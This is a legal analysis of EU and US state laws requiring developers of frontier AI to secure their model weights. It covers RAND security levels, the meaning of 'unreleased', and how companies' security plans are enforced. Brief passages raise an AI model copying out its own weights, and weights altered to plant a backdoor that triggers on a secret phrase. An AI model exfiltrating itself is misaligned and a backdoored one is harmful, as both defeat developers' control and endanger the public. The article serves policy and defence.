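# Legal duties to secure frontier AI model weights in the European Union and United States

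## Model weights and the laws that protect them

Model weights are the numbers inside a trained AI model that determine what it does. Leading companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce them, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Since 2025, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have adopted rules on how developers of the most capable models protect their weights and when they must report unauthorized access. The European rules call for adequate protection, while the American rules mostly require companies to write, publish and follow their own security plans.

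### What a thief gets

A language model converts text into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start as random values. During training, a program feeds the model large amounts of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After enough rounds, the model can write software or answer questions about chemistry. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the developer stores them as ordinary files, which take up terabytes for the largest models.

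The three state laws all define a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. This definition appears in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the California statute in a public database of AI laws. The EU's texts call these numbers "parameters".

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why weights matter more than an AI company's other secrets. They are the product of the company's spending on computing power, data and improvements to the training method. A rival who wanted to reproduce them legitimately would have to pay for all of that again, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and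 the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them anyway. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so GPT-4's training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These models are old and prices have changed, but weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to make than to run.

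Someone who steals a model's weights can get around most of the developer's safeguards. Filters on prompts and answers, checks on account holders, and bans for abuse work only when the model runs on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Other safeguards, such as the model's refusal to help with a weapon, are trained into the model and remain in the stolen file, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them by training the model further on examples of their own choosing (fine-tuning). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes this problem for models whose developers publish the weights, and the same problem applies to stolen weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the likely next step, in which the thief redistributes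 the model at scale without its safeguards.

A developer may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because copying leaves the original in place. If it does notice, it cannot recall, patch or switch off the copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had given it to selected researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. In both cases the copy came from someone who had received the weights with permission. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of outright theft as of December 2025. The lack of public cases offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the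 well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The law also has a practical reason to single out weights, because a company can restrict access to them more easily than to its other technical secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many employees need to know it. The weights are far too large to memorize, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, since most work can go through an interface that passes prompts in and answers out while the file stays where it is. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report, describes the know-how behind the models as scattered over source code, documents, conversations and people. Unlike weights, it generally cannot be isolated as a single digital object. A company could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose its technical lead if its employees reveal that know-how in conversation.

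### The RAND scale

Discussions of weight security usually use a five-level scale from RAND's 2024 report, which rates a system by the strongest attacker it should stop. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can probably thwart amateurs. SL2 should stop most professional but opportunistic attackers, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target in mind. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, meaning the company's own staff. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which are mainly the agencies of powerful states. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the very best of those institutions. Each level includes the protection of those below it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) restates the scale, saying that a system at the first four levels "can likely" thwart its attackers, but requiring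 only that one could plausibly claim this for a system at SL5.

RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts in national security, information security and AI. It compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device to bribery and military takeover, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level at which the attack it blocks becomes feasible. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but much less about states, so SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for national security, are less well supported than the levels below them.

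The scale is still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes up its highest level and draws on US government standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Estimates of which level companies have reached are mostly guesswork. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and added that nobody states this publicly. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They think some of the gaps could close fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would likely take years, and that companies lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have.

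### The four instruments

As of early December 2026 the EU's rules and California's statute are in force. New York's and Illinois's follow on 1 January 2027.

| Instrument | Status | In force | Who falls under it | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the EU code | Article 55 is binding law; the code is voluntary | Article 55: 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Code: final text of 10 July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
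| California SB 53 | Statute | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the security plan only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Statute | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute | 1 January 2027; security plan and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |

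California enacted the first of the three state laws on 29 September 2025, and the other two states copied much of its text. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of her state's law on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it with the legislature, and signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also moves the effective date from 90 days after the original became law to 1 January 2027.

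Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), or on 7 July according to an alert from Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a framework that covers weight security begins a year later, as does the requirement for a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York imposes. The section on incidents has no later start date, so throughout 2027 Illinois will require developers to report certain incidents involving weights but will not yet require a plan to prevent them. The gap matters little in practice, since the same companies will have to publish a framework under the laws of California and New York.

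In all three states, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. If the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish the framework. Frontier developers below that threshold must still report incidents, but no state requires them to describe how they guard their weights. Revenue is a sensible proxy for a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance but a poor proxy for danger, because a model's weights are no less useful to a thief when they come from a start-up with little revenue.

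The European threshold is ten times lower and does not depend on revenue. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. If a company with $2 billion in revenue trained a model on 3 × 10^25 operations and offered it in Europe, Article 55 would apply but none of the three state laws would. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations would have to provide adequate security under EU law, while the three state laws would require it to report incidents but not to have a security plan.

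The scope of these laws may change. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, though only the legislature can change them. New York's new office can issue rules to implement the state's law and may consider further reporting requirements.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with the timetable for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. It did not propose delaying Article 55.

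### How a voluntary code acquires legal weight

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) repeats the phrase in its sixth commitment on safety and security and lists the measures signatories agree to take under it, starting with stating which attackers they intend to withstand.

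Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds providers whether or not they sign. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it meets its obligations until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. A provider that neither adheres to the code nor follows a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which means making its own case that its security is adequate, with no agreed list of measures to point to. The Commission will presumably compare that provider's measures with the code, which gives the code some influence over companies that refused to sign it.

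Signing the code is not a safe harbour, however. The AI Office's text states among its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could carry out every measure and still face a finding that its protection was inadequate. Missing a measure does not seem to breach the Act by itself, because the obligation lies in Article 55 and the code is a way of proving that a signatory has met it. A signatory that misses one would, however, have less evidence of compliance.

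The American statutes enforce a company's own commitments more directly. They require a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it writes, so breaking a commitment about weight security can itself be a violation.

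## Which weights the duties cover

All three state laws apply their security requirement to "unreleased" model weights, but none defines the word. It could mean the weights of a model that the company has not yet launched as a product, or weights that it has not published for anyone to download. If customers can use a model only through a website or a programming interface, the requirement would end at launch under the first meaning but continue under the second. The EU code uses the same word but also states when protection may stop, which removes most of the doubt.

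### Where the phrase came from

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including one to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The full text, which appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, commits the companies to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text of a second round that September, kept the wording on weights but compared each new model with the company's own best model instead of the industry's.

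Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, said in a California State Senate press release that the bill codifies voluntary commitments. Section 22757.12(a)(7) of the bill requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. Section 1421(1)(g) of New York's law and section 10(a)(7) of Illinois's repeat the clause word for word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model, so an interpretation that prevails in one state will probably influence the other two.

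The 2023 promise covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but the state legislatures kept only "unreleased". The 2023 phrase could mean weights that are both proprietary and unreleased, or it could mean two separate classes. On the second reading, the promise still covered a company's secret weights after the product launched, because they were still proprietary. The state laws omit "proprietary", so whether they cover secret weights after launch depends on what "unreleased" means.

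### Not yet launched, or not available for download

Another line of the same statute best supports the launch reading. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report that includes "the release date of the frontier model". This requirement also covers models that customers reach only through an interface, so "release" there must mean launch, and courts often presume that a word keeps its meaning throughout a statute. The July 2023 commitments also listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among "currently released models", although neither developer had published the weights. Journalists use the word this way too. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote of the "partial release" of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and of government evaluations of "unreleased" models.

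In the security clause, however, the adjective describes the weights, and a company can release a model without releasing its weights. The statute also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so the legislature could have written "undeployed" if it had wanted to protect weights only until launch.

The 2023 texts also support reading "release" as making weights available for download, since an "unsanctioned release" of weights can hardly mean a premature product launch. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), records the companies' agreement that weights should "be released only when intended". In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien took that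 sentence to be about open-sourcing. They noted that the announcement did not explain how a company should decide whether to publish its weights.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) criticised SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, for using "deploy" and "release" without defining either. It proposed reserving "release" for making the weights and code available, and "deployment" for running a system that uses them. Adopting this distinction would have avoided the ambiguity in SB 53, which defines "deploy" broadly enough to cover both and still leaves "release" undefined.

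Suppose a company launches a model on 1 March and sells access only through an interface. Under the launch reading, the security clause stops applying to the model's weights that day, although they are still as useful to a thief. Under the download reading, the clause applies for as long as the company keeps the weights to itself. The download reading seems better, because it would be odd for a law about catastrophic risk to drop a model from the security plan just as the public starts using it. Even under the launch reading, the framework would still cover the weights at least partly, because it must also cover mitigations for catastrophic risk, which the statute defines to include risk from a model's "storage". A cautious company can avoid the question by writing a plan that covers all its unpublished weights. New York's new office could settle the question for that state by rule.

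The EU code is clearer, because its sixth commitment has signatories protect their models and the physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle", until the parameters are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". The commitment therefore continues after a product launch. The word "unreleased" appears in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3, which list measures for storing weights and for controlling the software that can reach them. Reading it to mean that these measures lapse at launch would leave signatories with a duty to protect launched models but few of the specific measures for doing so. Appendix 4.3 also covers parameters "while in use" and gives limits on the rate of output as an example, which makes most sense for a model that is already serving customers. The AI Office's text calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, which also favours reading "unreleased" as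 "not publicly available for download".

### Modification and transfer, but not access

The state clause covers "modification or transfer" of weights and does not mention access. Transfer covers ordinary theft, where someone copies the weights to a machine outside the company's control. Modification covers sabotage, such as an employee altering the weights so that the model behaves differently when its input contains a secret phrase.

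An intruder could do harm without transferring or modifying the weights. For example, an outsider with a stolen password might use the company's own servers to run a version of the model that has no safeguards. Read literally, the weight-security clause does not require a framework to address this. The EU commitment names "unauthorised access" alongside unauthorised releases and theft. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Nee's article for privacy professionals, lists unauthorized access among the threats that the Illinois law requires developers to guard against, which goes further than the clause itself. The difference is smaller in practice, since a company can hardly prevent copying without controlling who can reach the file. The states' definitions of a reportable incident do include access, and they omit the word "unreleased".

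It is also unclear whether a model that copied out its own weights would count as one of the "internal or external parties" in the state clause. The EU code avoids this ambiguity by including AI models in its definition of insider threats.

### Checkpoints and fine-tuned variants

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. The state definitions cover only parameters "in a frontier model", meaning one that "was trained" above the 10^26 threshold. If a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and someone steals the checkpoint saved at 8 × 10^25, a literal reading would not cover the stolen file, because it is not yet a frontier model. But all three states treat a company as a frontier developer once it has started to train a frontier model, which suggests that a model can count as one before its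 training is complete. Checkpoints saved after the run passes 10^26 operations do not raise this doubt. The EU commitment covers development before a model reaches the market, although signatories may phase in the measures as the model's capabilities grow.

The developer's own fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a company that publishes a base model but keeps a fine-tuned version private still has unreleased weights to protect.

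The law is less clear when an outsider does the fine-tuning. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold, which seems to exclude a company that downloads a large model and fine-tunes it with little computing power. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, that bill stopped counting a fine-tuned model as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no such threshold, and *More on SB 53* points out that the law does not make clear whether the original developer must update its transparency report after an outsider modifies the model. This uncertainty matters less for weight security, because outsiders mostly obtain weights that the developer has already published.

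The code treats fine-tuned variants as versions of one model. For managing risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and their counterparts with few or no safeguards. The commitment therefore covers a version that the developer never trained to refuse dangerous requests, even if no customer uses it. A thief would not have to remove safeguards from such a version.

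### Copies on other companies' servers

Many developers run their models in data centres that belong to cloud companies, and some may let customers run a model on their own machines. The state clause has no geographical or ownership limit. The developer's framework must apply to its frontier models, including copies on rented servers. Sending the weights to the cloud company is an authorized transfer, but if an employee of that company copied them elsewhere, that would be an unauthorized transfer by an external party. The framework should therefore address this risk, although the clause does not prescribe contract terms. The cloud company has no duty of its own under these laws unless it is also a large frontier developer.

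It is also unclear whether weights count as released when a customer has a copy on its own server, because they have left the developer but the public cannot download them. Meta's LLaMA was in this position before it leaked. "Unreleased" can reasonably cover such weights, since a company that shares them under restrictions still has something to protect. The California and New York laws also exclude from "deploy" any access that a developer gives mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and the Illinois General Assembly added "researching" to that list. Giving the weights to an outside tester would therefore not be a launch, and would not count as a release on either reading.

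Under the EU code, a restricted copy remains protected because the commitment ends only when the parameters are made public or securely deleted. Appendix 4.2 calls for "accountability over all copies" of stored parameters and suggests a registry of every device and location that holds them. A signatory could not exclude copies on a partner's machines simply because it does not own the hardware.

### Models meant for open release

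A company that intends to publish a model's weights must protect them until it does, because on the download reading they still count as unreleased. An early leak would take away the company's chance to finish its safety tests or decide against publishing. Both the EU commitment and the state clause stop applying to the weights after publication, since anyone can then download them.

The two readings give different results if the company releases a model in stages. SmarterX, a company that covers AI for businesses, describes a plan by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab to offer a model first through monitored interfaces and to widen access, up to full publication, only when the evidence supports it. During the interface stage, the company has launched the model but is still deciding whether publishing the weights would be safe. Under the launch reading, the state security clause would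 no longer cover the weights at that stage. The EU code lists holding back the weights "initially" as an example of a safety measure, and its security commitment continues to apply throughout.

The weight-security provisions protect a company's ability to decide when to publish its weights. None of them requires the company to keep its weights secret permanently, and other parts of the laws deal with the risks of publishing.

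### Imitation through outputs

A rival can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In a process called distillation, it sends the model many prompts through the ordinary interface and trains its own model to produce similar answers. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that on 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's model Fable on an industrial scale to build its own model, K3.

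Even if the accusation is true, distillation is not a "transfer" of weights under the state laws. Anthropic's file would have stayed where it was, and K3 would resemble Anthropic's model in behaviour but have different weights, produced by Moonshot's own training. For the same reason, distillation falls outside the EU code's definition of exfiltration, which covers accessing or transferring weights or associated assets from secure storage. A regulator might argue that a rival using false accounts has gained "unauthorised access" to the model, but the code's measures are meant to protect the parameters. Limits on the rate of output would slow distillation, though the code lists them as a way to prevent exfiltration. The case would be harder if an attacker calculated some of the original weights from a model's answers, because actual parameters would then have left the company.

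Excluding distilled models leaves a real commercial and strategic threat uncovered. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that these models could let Chinese competitors offer comparable capabilities at much lower prices. But reading "transfer" to cover them would extend a rule about guarding files to what customers may do with the answers they pay for, and nothing in the clause suggests that the legislatures intended this.

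### The exemption for weaker models

The EU code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is available for free. The state laws have no such exemption, so their clause covers any frontier model with unreleased weights, however far it has fallen behind other models.

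The code does not define "inferior", and one model is rarely better than another at everything. Suppose a closed model scores 60 on a test of general reasoning and 80 on a test of virology, while an open model scores 85 and 65. If average scores decided the matter, the closed model would be exempt, because it averages 70 and the open model averages 75. Yet someone who stole the closed model to help build a biological weapon would have a model that scores 15 points higher on virology than the open one.

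Appendix 2.2 of the code suggests a stricter test. It sets out when a signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a status that relieves the signatory of some other duties, such as outside evaluation. The model's scores must "all" be lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. This test fits the purpose of the security exemption much better than an average does, although it does not formally govern the exemption, and "inferior" presumably excludes a tie. Under this test, the closed model in the example would remain protected because of its virology score.

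Requiring a model to be worse at every skill, however trivial, would make the exemption almost useless. A sensible compromise would be to compare the two models' general ability and each dangerous capability the code singles out, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and to ignore an advantage in skills such as writing poetry. Both models should also be tested with suitable tools and further training, since a thief could add those to a stolen model.

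The glossary limits the comparison to single versions, so a signatory cannot combine one open model's strength in coding with another's in biology and claim that the pair outperforms its own model. The open model must also be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which excludes small specialised programs. The wording does not require the developer to have published the weights deliberately. On a literal reading, if a thief posted a leading model online, the commitment to protect that model would end, and every weaker model could also become exempt.

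More closed models can therefore become exempt as better open models appear, even if the closed models do not change. A closed model can also lose the exemption if its developer improves it. The exemption covers only the code's commitment, and Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity for any model with systemic risk.

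## The duty to publish and follow a security plan in California, New York and Illinois

A large frontier developer must publish a plan for protecting its unreleased weights and then follow it. The company decides how strong the protection will be, because no state has set a minimum, but a state can penalize the company for breaking its own plan. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill with a minimum standard of "reasonable" protection, but neither standard is in force.

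### Write, implement, comply with and publish

Section 22757.12(a) of California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. The seventh is the security of unreleased model weights. Others include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents.

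The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. Protocols are procedures, so a page of general principles would arguably not qualify. The developer must publish the framework on its own website, so giving a copy to the state is not enough.

The duties to implement and to comply overlap, but they seem to cover different failures. If a framework requires two employees to approve every copy of the weights, a developer that never builds the approval system has not implemented the framework, while one that builds the system but lets an engineer bypass it has implemented the framework but not complied with it. The penalty section mentions only a failure to comply, though a developer that never built the system would presumably have failed to comply too.

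These two verbs make a company's own written commitments enforceable. Before SB 53, a company that abandoned a measure in its published safety policy might already have faced complaints that it had misled customers, but no California AI law required it to follow the policy. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue over the broken commitment itself, even if no theft occurred.

Because the statute uses the verb "approaches", the developer has to describe its practices in the framework, but those practices do not have to be adequate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the lawmakers considering the bill, confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's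 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, repeats the passage. California courts often consult such analyses when a statute's wording is unclear.

A developer probably cannot answer that it does nothing to secure its weights, even though "whether" would literally allow that answer, because the seventh item refers to "cybersecurity practices to secure" them, which implies that some exist. A framework that left out the subject would lack a required item, so the developer would have failed to publish a "compliant document", which is itself a violation. However, an accurate description of weak practices seems to meet the requirement.

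Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. This would help an Attorney General challenge a description so thin that readers learn nothing from it. It would help less in challenging weak security, because the legislature's stated intent is "to create more transparency". The findings add that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no section makes due care a duty.

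### A lax plan kept and a strict plan broken

Suppose one company publishes a lax framework under which the weights sit on company servers behind ordinary passwords, all 900 engineers can copy them, and the company does not try to stop state hackers. The description is accurate, and the company follows it. A second company publishes a strict framework under which only 20 employees may reach the weights, two of them must approve each copy, and managers review the access list every quarter. The second company does all of this but forgets one quarterly review.

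Only the strict company has broken the law, because it failed to comply with its own framework. SB 53 has no exception for minor lapses or for lapses that the company later corrects. Three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation and for enforcement to focus on material failures, according to the floor analysis. The enacted text includes neither provision. The penalty depends on severity, though, so a forgotten review might cost the company little, and the Attorney General might reasonably decide not to sue.

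If a thief stole the lax company's weights the next day, the company would still not have violated the framework duty. But it might face claims under other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place.

The rule therefore gives companies a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises. If the strict company had written that it "aims to" review access "periodically", the missed review would probably not have been a violation. Publishing the framework discourages weak promises, because customers and journalists can read it and few companies would want to publish a sentence about 900 engineers and ordinary passwords. But a company embarrassed by that sentence could replace it with a vaguer one instead of improving its security.

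### Standards, reviews and changes

The first of the ten items concerns how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It does not require the developer to adopt any particular standard, but if the framework commits the developer to one, the developer must meet that standard's requirements. For example, a developer that promises to follow ISO/IEC 27001, a general international standard for managing information security, would have to carry out the risk assessments and internal audits that the standard requires.

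A promise to reach level SL3 on the RAND scale would be harder to enforce than a commitment to a specific action, such as limiting access to 20 people, because compliance is much harder to check. SL3 describes the attackers that a system can probably stop, so an Attorney General would need experts to show that the system would have failed against an attack that may never have happened.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year but only has to update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

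The rule does not stop a developer from weakening its security. The strict company could drop its quarterly reviews and explain that they took too much staff time. No official has to approve the change or find the reason convincing. The rule does let outsiders compare the two versions and read the company's explanation, unless the company has redacted the relevant passage. The statute does not define "material", so a developer may also decide that a change is too small to announce.

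SB 53 also leaves unclear which version of its framework binds a company during the 30 days it has to publish a change. If a company removes a safeguard on 1 March, it can wait until 31 March to publish the new version, and the public would meanwhile be reading a framework that the company no longer follows. The published version seems the better answer, since the law's purpose is to let the public know what a developer has committed to, but a company could argue that the 30 days would be pointless if it had to publish before changing anything.

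### False statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. A company with a lax framework could not lawfully tell the public that its weights were safe from foreign intelligence agencies, even if it followed that framework perfectly.

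Both bans exempt a false statement if it was both honest and reasonable when the company made it. The legislature added this exception late in the process. If a company announces that it has encrypted every copy of its weights, but an engineer has left an unencrypted copy on a forgotten server, the exception would probably protect the company if it had searched its systems carefully first. If an executive sincerely believed the claim but nobody had checked, the exception probably wouldn't apply, because the statement would be honest but not reasonable.

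The exception covers only the statement. If the company promised in its framework to encrypt every copy, it has failed to comply with the framework, no matter how carefully it searched.

The bans on false or misleading statements can also apply to the transparency reports that large frontier developers must publish. When they deploy a new frontier model, the report must summarize the steps they took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model. A company that skipped a security measure would therefore have to be careful not to imply in the summary that it had taken it.

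### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Redaction matters more for weight security than for most of the other items, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an intruder. A company might disclose that it limits who can copy the weights but black out the number of people and the software that controls their access. The word "necessary" should prevent a company from hiding a whole section when only a few details are dangerous, but no official reviews redactions in advance.

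A redacted commitment still binds the company, since the duty to comply covers the whole framework, but violations are hard to discover. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no express right to see the unredacted text, so the office would presumably have to use its general investigative powers or obtain the text during a lawsuit. The text should still exist because of the five-year retention rule. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also report violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation.

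The three business groups objected that making developers justify redactions was less effective than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information at all. Their approach would lower the risk of careless disclosure, but readers could no longer tell whether a company had hidden a measure or never adopted it.

### What differs in New York and Illinois

New York's list of ten matters is the same as California's, but its introductory wording is stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text that replaced the original RAISE Act, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter. This wording gives New York's Attorney General a better argument against a framework that devotes one general sentence to weight security. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*,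 a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, calls the required frameworks identical, which is true only of the topics they must cover.

California's legislature seems to have chosen the looser wording deliberately. The committee's list of late amendments includes "simplifying disclosure requirements", and the business groups thanked lawmakers for changing the level of detail required in the framework. A California court would therefore have some reason not to read "in detail" into SB 53. From January 2027, a company that uses one framework for every state will have to write it to New York's standard.

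"In detail" still does not mean "strong". The lax company could comply in New York by describing its weak passwords at greater length.

New York's larger innovation is the rulemaking power of the new office in its Department of Financial Services. Under Section 1429, the office may consider requiring further disclosures, including that companies send it their frameworks and share "plans and protocols". It could probably require every framework to state how many people can access the weights or which attackers the company has planned for. Its power to make a company give fewer people access is much more doubtful, because the section refers to reporting and publication and the statute sets no level of security for a rule to implement. California's agencies have no comparable power over frameworks.

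New York also forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that developers must register by 1 January 2027. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but does not describe how the company secures its model weights. Illinois has a similar requirement, for which Davis Wright Tremaine also gives the date 1 January 2027.

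New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which could matter for models that a company uses only internally. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only at its Texas offices, New York's framework duty would not cover that model's weights. SB 53 has no such express limit, although a company with no connection to California could presumably contest the state's authority over it.

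The Illinois General Assembly copied California's wording for the framework, including the word "approaches". Its act requires large frontier developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. It also gives a yearly independent auditor access to the unredacted framework, so the auditor will be able to compare the redacted commitments with what the company does.

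### The abandoned standard of reasonable protection

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have set a minimum standard of security. Section 22603(a)(1) would have required developers to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. These protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled and well-funded attacker, often working for a state, that tries to get inside an organisation's systems and stay there.

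Under this duty, a court could have found a company's security inadequate even if the company had followed its own plan exactly. The duty began before training and covered every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Because it did not use the word "unreleased", a product launch would not have raised the question of whether protection had ended. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It had no revenue threshold, so a well-funded start-up with few sales would have had to meet the standard.

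*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a forum post written while the bill awaited the governor's decision, called the mention of sophisticated attackers the bill's biggest flaw. The post quotes the clause without the word "reasonable", which appears in the version that the legislature passed. Without that word, a company could understandably worry about a legal duty to defeat a foreign intelligence service. The passed version would have required the company to plan for such attackers and take sensible precautions against them, but a successful attack by a state would not by itself have proved a violation.

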